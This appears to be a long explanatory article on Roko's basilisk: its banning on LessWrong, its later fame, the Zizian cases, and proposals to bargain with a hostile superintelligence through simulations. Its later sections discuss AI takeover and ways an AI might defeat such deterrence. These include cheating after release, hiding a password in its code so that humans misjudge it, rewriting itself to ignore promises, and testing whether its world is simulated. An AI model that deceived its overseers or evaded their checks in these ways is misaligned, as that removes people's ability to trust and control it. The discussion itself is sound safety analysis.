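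The scheme requires quantum noise to affect the result, but this can happen before the purchase. With a scratch card, the printer settles the result weeks before the sale. If quantum noise affected the order in which the cards were printed, then in some other branch a buyer with exactly the same memories holds a winning card and makes the same promise for the same reasons. Branching doesn't help if the prize depends on a fact that is the same in every branch, such as a distant digit of π.

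### Counting only the branches where one survives

Quantum suicide is a much more drastic thought experiment that also focuses on lucky branches. Several writers proposed it in the 1980s, and Max Tegmark popularized it in the 1990s. In it, a person's survival depends on a quantum event. If many-worlds is correct, some version of the person survives, and only the survivors have any later experiences. Quantum immortality is the further claim that people should therefore expect to find themselves alive whatever happens. This reasoning implies that a lottery player who would survive only by winning is certain to end up rich.

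The mistake is to average over the winners alone. The average prize is $300 million among the survivors but still $1 over all branches, and in almost all of those branches the player is dead and other people are grieving. The player has given up almost their entire future for an expected dollar. Nobody would accept this reasoning in a single world, even though the dead also experience nothing there and everyone who survives a gamble also finds themselves alive.

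The philosopher David Lewis took the argument more seriously. In a 2001 lecture, he held that believers in many-worlds should divide their expectations among only the branches in which they survive. He hoped that many-worlds was false, because most narrow escapes leave a person injured, and someone who kept surviving could expect to grow steadily older, sicker and more damaged with no prospect of an end.

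David Papineau replied in 2003 that Lewis had the decision theory wrong. He argued that, before the event, someone who believes in many-worlds has as much reason as anyone else to care about the branches in which they would die, and so should avoid the same risks as everyone else. Tegmark himself noted that the argument requires instantaneous death. People usually lose consciousness gradually, so the argument gives no reason to expect to survive ordinary causes of death.

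Part of the disagreement is about whether extra copies of a person have any value. *MWI, copies and probability*, a LessWrong post, includes Wei Dai's summary of three inconsistent views that many people hold. They value copies of themselves in other quantum branches, place no value on extra copies elsewhere in space, and think that both kinds deserve the same treatment. According to Wei Dai, people who resolve this by no longer valuing copies in other branches arrive at quantum immortality, since they think nothing of value is lost when most branches are lost. Roko seemed instead to value copies in both places. This is hard to reconcile with his lottery-ticket proposal, because if more copies are better, the many copies who lose should matter much more than the one who wins.

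Quantum immortality also comes up in the debate about AI. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Miller and Turchin consider someone who is certain to survive an AI catastrophe. That person will survive either by extraordinary luck or because the danger was small all along. Miller and Turchin ask whether the person can therefore bet now that the danger is small.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is either 1% or 99%, and both seem equally likely. Someone who survives should then be 99% confident that the chance was 1%. A bet that pays out only after the danger has passed should assume the lower figure, but this is also true if there is only one world, because the bettor can use the winnings only if they survive. The overall chance of catastrophe is still 50%, and anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use that number.

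Miller and Turchin also ask whether we might already see signs of our future survival, such as a war over Taiwan that slowed AI development. Branch weights give no reason to expect this, because the branches with such a war have the same weight whether or not the people in them survive later. Before the danger arrives, people should therefore expect such a war with exactly the probability that ordinary forecasting suggests.

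## The ban on discussion and what followed

Yudkowsky first answered Roko's post with an angry public comment. He quoted Roko's remark that one person at the Singularity Institute was so worried about punishment by a future AI that they had terrible nightmares. He called Roko an idiot and told him, in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might want to blackmail him. Only such thinking, he argued, could give them a motive to follow through. He said he was removing the post to spare people the nightmares and to avoid giving superintelligences that motive. "You have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought," he wrote, adding that he was disheartened that someone could be that clever and still not keep quiet about it.

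The post and its comments were deleted within four hours. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces the notice that Yudkowsky left in their place. He wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this was sufficient reason to remove it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He added that further comments on the topic would also be deleted.

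Yudkowsky banned discussion of the topic but did not ban Roko, who left anyway and deleted everything he had written on the site. Roko came back briefly in December 2010 under another name. He wrote, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas." He also regretted following the link that first got him interested in transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. He still thought the danger was real, though small.

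### Five years of enforcement

Moderators deleted later discussions too, sometimes leaving pages full of "comment deleted" markers. Users who wanted to debate the policy wrote cryptic posts that avoided naming the subject. In late 2010 one of them threatened to e-mail right-wing bloggers each time a moderator censored a post, hoping to get some harmful regulation passed and so make the end of the world very slightly more likely. This was ordinary blackmail, with a demand and a known sender, and Yudkowsky did not give in. He had told Roko to respond to acausal blackmail the same way.

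A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor wrote in RationalWiki's article on LessWrong that the forbidden idea was so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it for his readers' sanity, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. According to the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research that shares its reference articles with LessWrong, RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years because people on LessWrong could not explain what they thought. Worried readers began to e-mail RationalWiki's editors for help, so the editors wrote a separate article with a section of advice.

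The name "Roko's basilisk" began to trend on Google in late 2012, more than two years after the deletion. Charles Stross blogged about it in February 2013. Around then, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored discussion on Reddit, where he said his opponents' arguments were flawed but mostly declined to say why. In July 2014 *Slate* published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and that November the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk. When LessWrong users discussed the comic, Yudkowsky posted twelve paragraphs about RationalWiki, which nobody had brought up. One user called this poor damage control. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its own article about the basilisk.

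### What did Yudkowsky believe?

Accounts of the ban often conflate the claim that Yudkowsky thought Roko's argument was sound with the claim that he thought some version of it might harm people who read it.

The first claim is hard to reconcile with his original comment, in which he already said that the right response to acausal blackmail was to ignore it. But the comment supports the second claim, because he wrote that Roko had "potentially" given superintelligences more reason to do evil things, and that one should be extremely careful not to do that.

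In August 2014, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a longer explanation on Reddit. He said he had been shocked that Roko had promptly published an idea that Roko believed would get its readers tortured. Yudkowsky had dismissed Roko's friendly AI scenario at once, but had automatically generalised from it to a large class of similar scenarios and feared that one might survive the obvious objections. He admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko and had failed to make clear that he didn't think Roko was right. Elsewhere he called removing the post "a huge mistake".

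Yudkowsky wrote this four years later, when his reputation had suffered, so the 2010 comment is better evidence. The two accounts agree on the main point but differ somewhat in emphasis. In 2010 he treated Roko's post itself as a possible danger, while in 2014 he said the danger lay in unknown variants. The 2010 comment doesn't mention that he had dismissed the friendly AI in Roko's story and was worrying about other AIs.

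Even in 2014, Yudkowsky kept some of his objections to himself in case someone found a way around the ones he had published. This was consistent with his view of dangerous ideas, but outsiders could not tell whether he had any further objections.

### Information hazards and the Streisand effect

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information, such as the design of a weapon. People on LessWrong use it more loosely, to include arguments that can badly frighten someone even if they are false. Yudkowsky's notice mentioned that harm first.

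Yudkowsky argued for deletion because readers gained nothing from the basilisk and might lose something, however improbable the danger was. In "BLIT", vandals spray the lethal image on walls, and he remarked that the good characters are the ones who try to clean it off. His reasoning is valid if deleting something means that fewer people see it. On the internet, deletion can lead more people to see it, which is called the Streisand effect. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued to have an aerial photograph of her house removed from a website. Only six people had downloaded it before the lawsuit, two of them her lawyers, but more than 400,000 visited the site in the following month.

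Even a small chance that deleting Roko's post would publicize the idea is enough to make deletion do more harm than good by Yudkowsky's own standard. Suppose a thousand people would have read the post if he had left it up, and quick deletion cut that number to a hundred. Deletion then prevented 900 readings. If it also created a 0.1% chance that a million people would hear of the idea, it added a thousand readings on average.

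RationalWiki notes that LessWrong users had often posted silly extensions of the site's ideas, and that nearly all of these posts sank after a few downvotes. This is the best evidence that deleting Roko's post made the basilisk famous. But the basilisk did not become famous until late 2012, which suggests that the deletion was not the only cause and that journalists and RationalWiki were responsible for much of its fame. People can also easily overestimate how often censorship backfires, because successful censorship goes unnoticed. The Alignment Forum's article warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident, and quotes Bostrom's advice that "In many cases, the best response is no response".

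The ban also had a drawback for the people it was supposed to protect. The comments under Roko's post contained many good objections to his argument, and so did the later discussions that moderators removed. Someone who had already heard of the basilisk and was frightened by it could no longer read those objections on LessWrong.

### How many people were afraid of it?

The best figures come from the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, which was open to current and former users of the site. It asked whether they had ever felt "any sort of anxiety" about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no.

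RationalWiki takes this as a sign of "non-negligible ongoing concern". But a person who felt uneasy for one evening in 2010 and then forgot about it would have answered yes. The question also did not cover how bad the anxiety was or whether the person believed the argument, and people can fear things they think are false. Respondents chose to take part, which could have biased the result in either direction. People badly upset by the basilisk may have left the community, while those with a story to tell about it may have been keener to answer.

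Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and longtime LessWrong user, reported that "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". He found it funny that outsiders were so sure who was affected when they didn't know any such people. RationalWiki describes severely distressed readers, including some who were fairly sure the idea was silly and others who tried to work out how to erase the traces an AI could use to reconstruct them.

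These reports can all be true. As a hypothetical example, if LessWrong had 10,000 regular readers and the basilisk seriously distressed one in 500, that would be twenty people. Most users would never have met one, but nearly all twenty might have written to RationalWiki because it was almost the only site that would discuss the subject. The number of messages RationalWiki received is therefore little evidence of how common the fear was.

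Few people are on record as having believed the argument or something close to it. Roko did for a time, and the person with nightmares at least feared it. In December 2013 Michael Anissimov, MIRI's former advocacy director, wrote that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously". By then he had joined the neoreactionaries, a far-right movement that opposes democracy.

### Critics in the press and the universities

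Auerbach's *Slate* article was the most influential piece of criticism. He argued that people committed to timeless decision theory make the blackmail more likely to succeed by thinking about it, so the idea threatened only those who had already accepted Yudkowsky's other views. He wrote that at least some LessWrong members held all the necessary beliefs, though he did not accuse Yudkowsky of believing in the basilisk. He also repeated a friend's joke that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". He was more worried about people who thought they had risen above conventional morality than about the basilisk.

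Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in 2015 that Auerbach had never established how many users, if any, believed in the basilisk. He complained that such articles might lead readers to think only forum hobbyists cared about Newcomb's problem, which philosophers had debated for decades. But he put much of the blame on Yudkowsky's ban, which had left outsiders to reconstruct the episode from rumours and scraps of old discussions. His reply did not address Auerbach's moral worry about the habit of following a calculation wherever it leads, which Roko had shown when he called an unjust punishment utilitarian.

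Many critics have compared the affair to religion. RationalWiki advises readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". The anthropologist Beth Singler made the comparison more carefully in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). "Implicit religion" is scholars' term for commitments that take a religious form outside any recognised religion. Singler applies it to the expectation that the Singularity, the arrival of superintelligence, will be a being with intentions. She finds this notable in a community that hopes to perfect human reason and looks down on believers as "Goddists". Her sources include forum threads, blog posts and Yudkowsky's web pages, which show the form an idea took without establishing how many people lived by it.

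The critic Elizabeth Sandifer borrowed the basilisk for the title of her book *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, which discusses Yudkowsky alongside two neoreactionary writers, Curtis Yarvin and Nick Land. She is less interested in refuting Roko than in how a system of thought can produce a monster from its own premises. Land ranked Yudkowsky's outburst "among the most gloriously gone texts of modern times". Members of the rationalist community have resisted the association with neoreaction, and Scott Alexander, one of the community's best-known bloggers, published a long rebuttal of the movement in 2013.

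Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, makes a broader criticism in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that Silicon Valley's plans for superintelligence and space settlement rest on bad science and offer a kind of salvation through technology. Alexander had already responded to the general comparison with religion in a 2015 essay, "Is Everything a Religion?", pointing out that people have said the same of almost every movement with strong beliefs. The resemblance doesn't establish whether the beliefs are true, but it may help explain why an argument with so many weak steps could frighten people who knew the objections.

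Some people in and around the community have asked whether it should talk less about its stranger ideas. The Alignment Forum's article cites Peter Hurford, who argued that people stop listening to someone who advocates more than a few odd positions, and Ozy Frantz, who replied that looking odd attracts an audience open to new thinking. Both may be right about the basilisk: it probably put off some academic computer scientists, but it also gave LessWrong publicity that a paper on decision theory could not have, especially after 2018, when a shared joke about it brought Elon Musk and the musician Grimes together.

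### The Zizians

In 2025 the basilisk returned to the news in connection with a series of violent deaths. Outsiders call a small group with roots in the rationalist community the "Zizians", after Ziz LaSota, a blogger whom the authorities describe as its leader. According to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), its members appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. LaSota's lawyers say that she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

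Police and journalists link the group to six deaths. Two of the dead were members, though Courthouse News called all six deaths murders. In 2022, one member died of a gunshot wound during an alleged attack on a landlord in Vallejo, California. Rita and Richard Zajko were shot dead at home in Pennsylvania on New Year's Eve that year. The landlord was killed in January 2025. That same month, the other member, Ophelia Bauckholt, died when a US Border Patrol agent opened fire during a traffic stop in Vermont. David Maland, another agent, also died there.

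Early in 2026, WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) counted seven members in jail in three states, all awaiting trial. A California court had planned to try two defendants over the 2022 attack on the landlord in October 2025. One of the seven, Daniel Blank, left jail on bail in February, as Fortune (2026) reported. The other cases have moved slowly:

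- **Vermont.** Prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut of killing Maland and firing at two other agents. In the government's account, she drew a handgun and fired without warning. Her lawyer says that agents forced her and Bauckholt out of the car, after which shots were fired, at least one agent being among those who fired. Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence in border patrol agent* (2026) reports that she has pleaded not guilty to all four charges, and that after 18 months her lawyer had received only limited evidence. A hearing in late September was the first in more than a year, according to Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*. She could face the death penalty if a jury convicts her.
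- **Pennsylvania.** In June 2026 prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents. They believe she did not act alone. She denies any involvement, and in court filings she suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. She also faces a charge of supplying the gun that killed Maland.
- **Maryland.** LaSota, Zajko and Blank face state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs. LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. A judge ordered an evaluation of her mental competence after her lawyer said she might be unfit to stand trial, the news agency AP reported. In November she was preparing to represent herself, according to Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

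ABC News also mentions an earlier charge against LaSota for obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths. None of the charges it lists against her is for a killing.

The link with the basilisk comes from LaSota's blog. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that she had been preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted a passage in which she described coming to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, a coalition of all unfriendly AIs would have her "tortured until the end of the universe". This nearly reverses Roko's argument, in which a friendly AI punishes people for doing too little. LaSota also wrote about never yielding to such threats, a position close to that of Yudkowsky and many others on LessWrong.

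This is good evidence that acausal threats influenced LaSota's beliefs, but much weaker evidence about why anyone died. The charges do not depend on decision theory, and the Pennsylvania prosecutor spoke of a family quarrel. Zajko had been estranged from her parents, and her mother had sent her a conciliatory text message hours before the shooting. Hundreds of respondents to the 2016 survey said the basilisk had made them anxious, so such anxiety does not usually lead to violence. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that taught the community's methods, told the *Times* that the broader belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everyone is already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

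A rule of never yielding could still make an ordinary conflict worse if someone applied it to landlords or the police. But refusing a threat doesn't require attacking whoever makes it. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a game in which two players must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. If the other player demands $6 and he thinks $5 is fair, he agrees with a probability slightly below five in six. The other player then gets a little less than $5 on average, so demanding more gains them nothing. He added that he was "not locked into warfare" with people who make such demands.

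## Paying a hostile superintelligence to spare humanity

In Roko's argument, a future AI influences people who live before it. Other writers have tried to reverse this, so that people alive today could influence an AI that later takes over the world. By then nobody could fight the AI or offer it anything it couldn't take, but it might spare humans if it thought that someone beyond its reach would reward it for doing so. Roko's 2010 post included trades with unfriendly AIs in other branches, and a version of the idea dates from 2007.

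### Nelson's promise to a rogue AI

In 2007 Rolf Nelson put a proposal to SL4, a mailing list on which people discussed superintelligence before LessWrong existed. He imagined two possibilities for the year 2040. Either someone builds a friendly AI, or someone accidentally releases a rogue AI whose only goal is to calculate a certain number, C, to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI is about to turn the whole Earth into a computer for this purpose, which will kill everyone. Nelson suggested making a public promise in advance:

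1. If the friendly AI arrives, Nelson will ask it in 2050 to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations.
2. The copy will run until it is about to destroy humanity.
3. If it goes ahead, Nelson will switch it off before it finishes C. If it makes itself friendly instead, it may finish C by harmless means.

A real rogue AI in 2040 will have read this promise on the internet. It can't tell whether it is the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050, so it has a reason to behave as the copy should.

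Nelson later found a forerunner and discussed it on his blog in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). The philosopher Adam Elga had imagined that Dr. Evil, safe in his fortress, learns that someone has made a duplicate of him in an identical fortress and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded in 2004 that Dr. Evil should surrender because he can't tell which of the two he is, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this answer. Nelson guessed that Elga himself would not have surrendered. Nelson admitted that no human, himself included, would change course because of such an argument, and wondered whether an AI might.

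Nelson also worked out an example in which two programmers, Alice and Bob, each offer to build a friendly AI. One would succeed and the other would build a selfish AI by mistake, but nobody can tell which. A coin toss decides who builds it, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Suppose Alice is the competent one, and she announces that if she wins, her AI will simulate the AI Bob would have built and switch it off unless it lets people live freely. The selfish AI values complete control at 1, control alongside a free humanity at 0.999, and being off at 0. If *p* is the probability that the selfish AI is in Alice's simulation, seizing complete control is worth 1 − *p* to it, while tolerating people is worth 0.999 either way. It should therefore tolerate them if *p* is above one in a thousand, and people survive whoever wins the toss.

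Nelson had in mind a promise of about 0.001% of humanity's future resources, and thought this worthwhile even if it only cut the risk of destruction from 50% to just under 49.9995%. He proposed leaving the details to the friendly AI, which could work out afterward which promise would have been most effective.

One LessWrong commenter objected that a rogue AI might start by rewriting itself so that it couldn't understand such promises. Another calculated when this would help the AI. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of finishing its calculation if it uses the whole Earth and a 95% chance if it doesn't. An AI that has rewritten itself this way will always fail inside a simulation, so it gains from the rewrite only if it is more than about 96% sure that it is in the real world.

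Nelson thought the strategy would probably fail but might be worth trying. In 2007 he warned that the AI might destroy the world before it had considered the matter, or that its makers might build in the assumption that their world is real. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), his updated list, adds that people may not bother to run the simulations once the danger has passed, and that an AI may have a policy of ignoring coercion.

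### Anthropic capture

Nick Bostrom named the idea "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, it occurs when an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in a way that the simulators will reward. This can happen even if there are no simulators. Bostrom pointed out that a young superintelligence would take little computing power to simulate, because it has used only a small part of one planet's resources, so an advanced civilisation could run a great many such simulations.

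The effect depends on what the AI wants. Suppose an AI is 99% sure it is in a simulation and wants as many paperclips as possible, the standard example of a goal with no human value. If it could make 10^24 paperclips in the real world and only a billion in a simulation, nearly all the paperclips it can expect come from the 1% chance that its world is real, so it will act as if its world is real. An AI that wants just forty-five paperclips could get them in either world, so it has good reason to please the simulators.

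Nelson's rogue AI was of this second kind, since finishing its calculation would satisfy its goal. His promise gave a paperclip maximiser little reason to cooperate, especially if it did not value simulated paperclips.

### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi gave the fullest version of the idea in a LessWrong post, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). "Unaligned" has largely replaced "unfriendly" as the word for an AI with the wrong goals, and alignment is the problem of giving it the right ones. Matolcsi's scheme solves the paperclip maximiser's problem by paying it outside the simulation:

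1. Humans in some branches solve alignment, build a superintelligence that shares their goals, and settle a large part of the universe.
2. They use a small fraction of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build their first superintelligence. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that is only just capable of taking over a world.
3. When an unaligned AI takes over a simulated world, the humans outside watch what it does.
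4. The AI passes the test if it stops anyone from building a rival and rewrites itself so that it will leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years. The humans then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe.
5. If it harms the simulated humans, or tries to find out whether they are simulated before it has rewritten itself, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

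An AI that has really taken over can't tell that it is not being tested.

| | AI is in a simulation | AI is in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Spares humans | gains 10 planets | gives up 1 planet |
| Kills humans | gets a server at best | keeps everything |

If *p* is the chance that the AI is in a simulation, sparing humans is worth 10 × *p* − (1 − *p*) planets more than killing them. The AI should therefore spare them if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. A larger reward of 1,000 planets would lower this threshold to 1/1,001.

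The AI will become more confident over time that its world is real, since nobody is likely to simulate the conquest of a whole galaxy just to test an AI. It therefore has to rewrite itself early, so that by the time it is sure, it can no longer want to harm the people on Earth.

Matolcsi listed how many planets he would give the AI for different outcomes. He would deduct planets in proportion to the number of people it killed while taking over. He would still give it two if it permanently left some humans alive and free, or if it killed everyone but kept them running as conscious digital copies. It could earn another ten by improving Earth in ways the inhabitants didn't object to.

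He thought humans could get more from an AI that mainly wants to survive, or that has one large but finite task. If it hands power to an aligned successor, the simulators guarantee its survival. If it merely spares humans, it has a 50% chance of surviving, and if it harms them needlessly, at most a 25% chance. Such an AI has little use for a whole universe, so it could benefit from giving up most of it in exchange for safety.

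Matolcsi suggested running so many simulations that an AI would think it was probably inside one, but several commenters replied that this would not influence an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI should care only about how much humans would give it in total and how likely they are to be able to do so. It would get the same total from a million simulations offering ten planets each as from one offering ten million. Matolcsi agreed but wanted to keep the simulations for AIs that are less given to acausal reasoning and might still consider which world they are in.

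The simulations also raise an ethical problem, because the people in them might suffer. Matolcsi would prefer to fill the simulated worlds with actors or unconscious imitations. If that proved impossible, he would give everyone in them an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed. The simulated AI can't be an unconscious imitation, because if humans refused to create conscious AIs in simulations, a conscious AI would know it was in the real world.

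### Why humans have to succeed somewhere

The reward has to come from resources the hostile AI doesn't control. Suppose it gave humans half the universe, and they used 1% of the universe to reward it. It would end up with 51% instead of the 100% it could have kept. In Matolcsi's scheme, humans who solved alignment reward the AI for sparing humans who did not. He accepts that this is acausal trade. The successful humans give up ten planets to save one, which is a bad trade for anyone who only wants to maximize total welfare. Matolcsi would accept it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

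The AI has a reason to cooperate even if the other branches don't exist. Suppose there is only one world, and humans had a 50% chance of solving alignment. If they failed, nobody will run the simulations, and the AI that took over gets nothing for sparing them. But the AI can't tell whether they failed or whether they succeeded and are simulating it, so it has the same reason to spare people as before.

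This changes if humans would only predict the AI's behaviour, rather than run a simulation that the AI might be in. An AI that controls a world then knows that the humans there failed. If many-worlds is correct, it can still earn paperclips in another branch, provided it values paperclips there. If there is only one world, nobody can pay it. Only an updateless agent would then spare people, for the same reason it would pay $100 after losing Nesov's coin toss.

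Whether the other branches are real matters more to the humans. If neither those branches nor similar failed civilisations elsewhere in a vast universe exist, the successful humans are giving away ten planets for people who might have died but didn't. One participant in the discussion under Matolcsi's post cared only about the real world. Someone with this view has a reason to make the promise while the danger lasts, but no reason to keep it afterwards.

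### Soares's objections to bargaining with an AI

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2022 that decision theory would not save humanity from an unaligned AI. He was answering people who expected an AI that followed a logical decision theory to be cooperative by nature. But such an agent, like PrudentBot, defects against anyone who would cooperate regardless of what it does.

Soares considered people who have a paperclip maximiser locked in a box. They offer to release it if it will leave them half the universe. They study its code, decide that there is a 50% chance it will keep the bargain, and let it out, because an expected quarter of the universe seems better than their other options. But they can't distinguish an AI that intends to cheat from one that doesn't, so they would release either. Cheating therefore doesn't reduce the AI's chance of release, and it doubles what the AI gets. To change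 its behaviour, the people would have to release it only if it really was going to keep the bargain.

Humans would need to understand the AI's mind well enough to rule out any hidden plan to cheat. Soares expected the AI to be good at keeping them from doing so. For example, it could add a part to its own mind that made it cooperate only with those able to find a password there. A far more intelligent alien could read the password and get its cooperation, while humans would see only a few obscure details in code that otherwise looked trustworthy.

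He argued that people who could check a mind this thoroughly would have solved most of alignment, and would do better to build an AI that helped them without any bargain. They would also have to describe what they wanted done with their half of the universe in terms the AI could not misread, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

This is a strong objection to releasing an AI in exchange for a promise, but a much weaker one to Matolcsi's scheme, in which the humans doing the checking have already solved alignment and have a superintelligence to help them. They can watch what the simulated AI does before they pay it, so whether they pay does depend on its choice. Matolcsi also thought they could avoid most of the difficulty of describing what they want, because they are asking the AI only to leave people alone. An AI that can guess even roughly what the simulators will reward should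 conclude that it shouldn't kill everyone.

Soares also objected to simulations that make a disobedient AI worse off. He regarded them as threats, and thought that an AI with a good decision theory would ignore them, as Yudkowsky had advised Roko to do. Nelson's plan to switch the AI off comes close to such a threat. Matolcsi tried to avoid the problem by ensuring that every simulated AI would be glad to have existed, including those that failed the test. This is probably enough for a paperclip maximiser, which loses no paperclips because of the offer. Soares still saw a threat if the AI cared about the average quality of its own experiences, since thousands of copies on small servers would lower that average.

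### How much could the successful branches pay?

In reply to an earlier version of the idea, Soares had pointed out that a 20% chance of success doesn't mean that humans succeed in 20% of branches. They might succeed in nearly all of them or almost none, and the forecaster can't tell which. If success from here would take 75 lucky quantum coincidences, each with a 50% chance, the successful branches have a weight of one in 2^75, or about one in 4 × 10^22. Soares estimated that even if people in those branches gave up everything they had, they could barely buy one star for the others.

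The AI might also lose more than a planet by sparing humans. The fastest way to expand into space could be to turn all of Earth into factories, so leaving it habitable might delay the expansion. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe permanently out of range, because space is expanding. If alien civilisations are also expanding towards us, Matolcsi estimates the loss at no more than one part in 100 million.

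The table shows what fraction of their resources the successful humans would have to hand over to make up for the AI's loss, assuming that every branch contains the same resources and that the AI values them in proportion to their amount.

| Weight of successful branches compared with failed ones | AI gives up one star | One year's delay, no aliens | One year's delay, expanding aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
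| 1 in 10 | 1 in 4 × 10^21 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 40 trillion | 20% | more than everything |
| 1 in 2^75 | everything | more than everything | more than everything |

The price is trivial at one in ten. At one in a billion, humans could still buy a star very cheaply but would struggle to pay for a year's delay, so the scheme depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows.

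In the discussion under his post, Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that the weight had to be far above one in 2^75. Soares works on AI safety, which makes sense only if his work reduces the risk by a worthwhile amount. Greenblatt supposed that his whole career reduces it by one in 10 billion. Quantum noise could decide whether Soares catches a cold and loses a week's work. One week is about a thousandth of a twenty-year career, so it changes the risk by roughly one in 10 trillion, which is still billions of times more than one in 2^75.

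Greenblatt admitted that the argument was rough. It overlooks the possibility that Soares's work is valuable on average because it matters a great deal in some of the situations humanity may be in, and not at all in others. Soares replied that his choices matter only where the outcome is sensitive to them. He had meant 75 as the number of coincidences at which survivors could no longer afford a star, not as an estimate. But if humanity is doomed, his best guess was that saving it now would take more than 75. He thought it would very likely have taken fewer if the effort had started fifty years earlier.

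Matolcsi did not see why the AI should count only branches that split off recently. Humans in a branch that split off two centuries earlier could also solve alignment and run the same simulations. They could also tamper with the simulated AI's reasoning to make it underestimate humanity's chances of solving alignment. A real AI that concluded those chances were tiny would then have to consider whether someone had planted that conclusion.

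### Which survivors would pay for us?

Soares pointed out that the people who care most about us are in branches that split from ours recently, but if our branch is doomed, nearly all of those are too. Branches that separated long ago may have done better, but their inhabitants are different people, who could choose to help any of a vast number of failed civilisations.

Matolcsi answered that survivors with many lost relatives also have many surviving ones to share the cost, so only the ratio matters. He added that our willingness to pay is evidence that similar people elsewhere would pay for us. Soares had compared this to a small child taking credit for a firefighter's rescue. Matolcsi thought the comparison was fair if the rescuers were a distant and far more competent civilisation, but not if they included genetic copies of people alive today.

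In a separate discussion, Soares restated the hope as an insurance scheme. Each civilisation that survives spends a millionth of its resources on civilisations that did not. If one in a thousand survives, and the hostile AIs demand a thousand times what they give up, every lost civilisation still receives a trillionth of its universe, which would be billions of stars. But insurance works badly when all its members suffer losses at once, and Soares feared that civilisations as unprepared as ours would nearly all fail together. Better-prepared civilisations could find safer partners.

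### Rival offers

According to Soares, the offer from humanity's survivors would compete with offers from AIs in other doomed branches. One such AI might offer to make two planets' worth of paperclips in exchange for one planet's worth of staples. The survivors might also have to guess whether the AI in a failed branch wanted paperclips, gold obelisks or something nobody had thought of.

Matolcsi replied that survivors could simulate how humans build unaligned AIs and take a fair sample of the goals that result. Each goal would then be about as common among the simulated AIs as among the real ones. In a later comment he imagined a paperclip maximiser and a corkscrew maximiser, one real and one simulated. God tells them that they are the only two AIs in existence, but not which one is real. In his view, each should give up a planet for the chance of ten, even though neither is a copy of the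 other.

Soares thought that the example assumed its conclusion. God's announcement gives the two AIs equal chances of being real, but an actual AI would have to work out its chances from everything it knew about itself and its world. If the simulators spread their guesses over a million times more possibilities than really occur, only one simulation in a million would resemble a real case, so a real AI could recognise that it was probably real. Matolcsi saw no reason why a young AI should know more about which worlds are real than a civilisation that had studied the question for ages. The argument depends on how well each side can predict the other, and nobody has shown which would be better at it.

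Another commenter suggested that the errors might cancel out. A mistaken simulation of our AI could be an accurate simulation of somebody else's, so survivors in different branches would end up paying to save one another's doomed counterparts. This requires the survivors' mistaken simulations, taken together, to match real AIs about as often as those AIs occur, which is roughly what Soares doubted.

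One commenter pointed out that the AI could also run simulations. An AI that expected to conquer most branches could promise to simulate young AIs there and reward those that ignored humans. The commenter compared the situation to two people dividing a pie when one of them would almost certainly win a fight over it. If humans had only a small chance of winning, they should expect only a small share, perhaps enough to keep humanity alive for a year instead of a billion years.

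Matolcsi replied that running the simulations would take few resources compared with the rewards. An AI that wants only paperclips has no reason to give up more than a planet's worth of resources to keep a planet, while some humans would gladly give up far more to save Earth. Greenblatt thought that about one part in 100 million of the expected resources would be enough. He guessed that evolved species like ours would control about half of all resources, and expected the offer to be sufficient even if the true share was one in a thousand.

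### Would the AI believe the offer?

Soares was confident that a superintelligence could tell when it was in the real world, because reality offers far more computing power than any simulation people could run today. An AI could test this by factoring enormous numbers or by seeing how the stock market responds to its trades. Matolcsi agreed about simulations run with present technology, but the simulators he had in mind would control many galaxies and could interfere with the AI's senses and thoughts.

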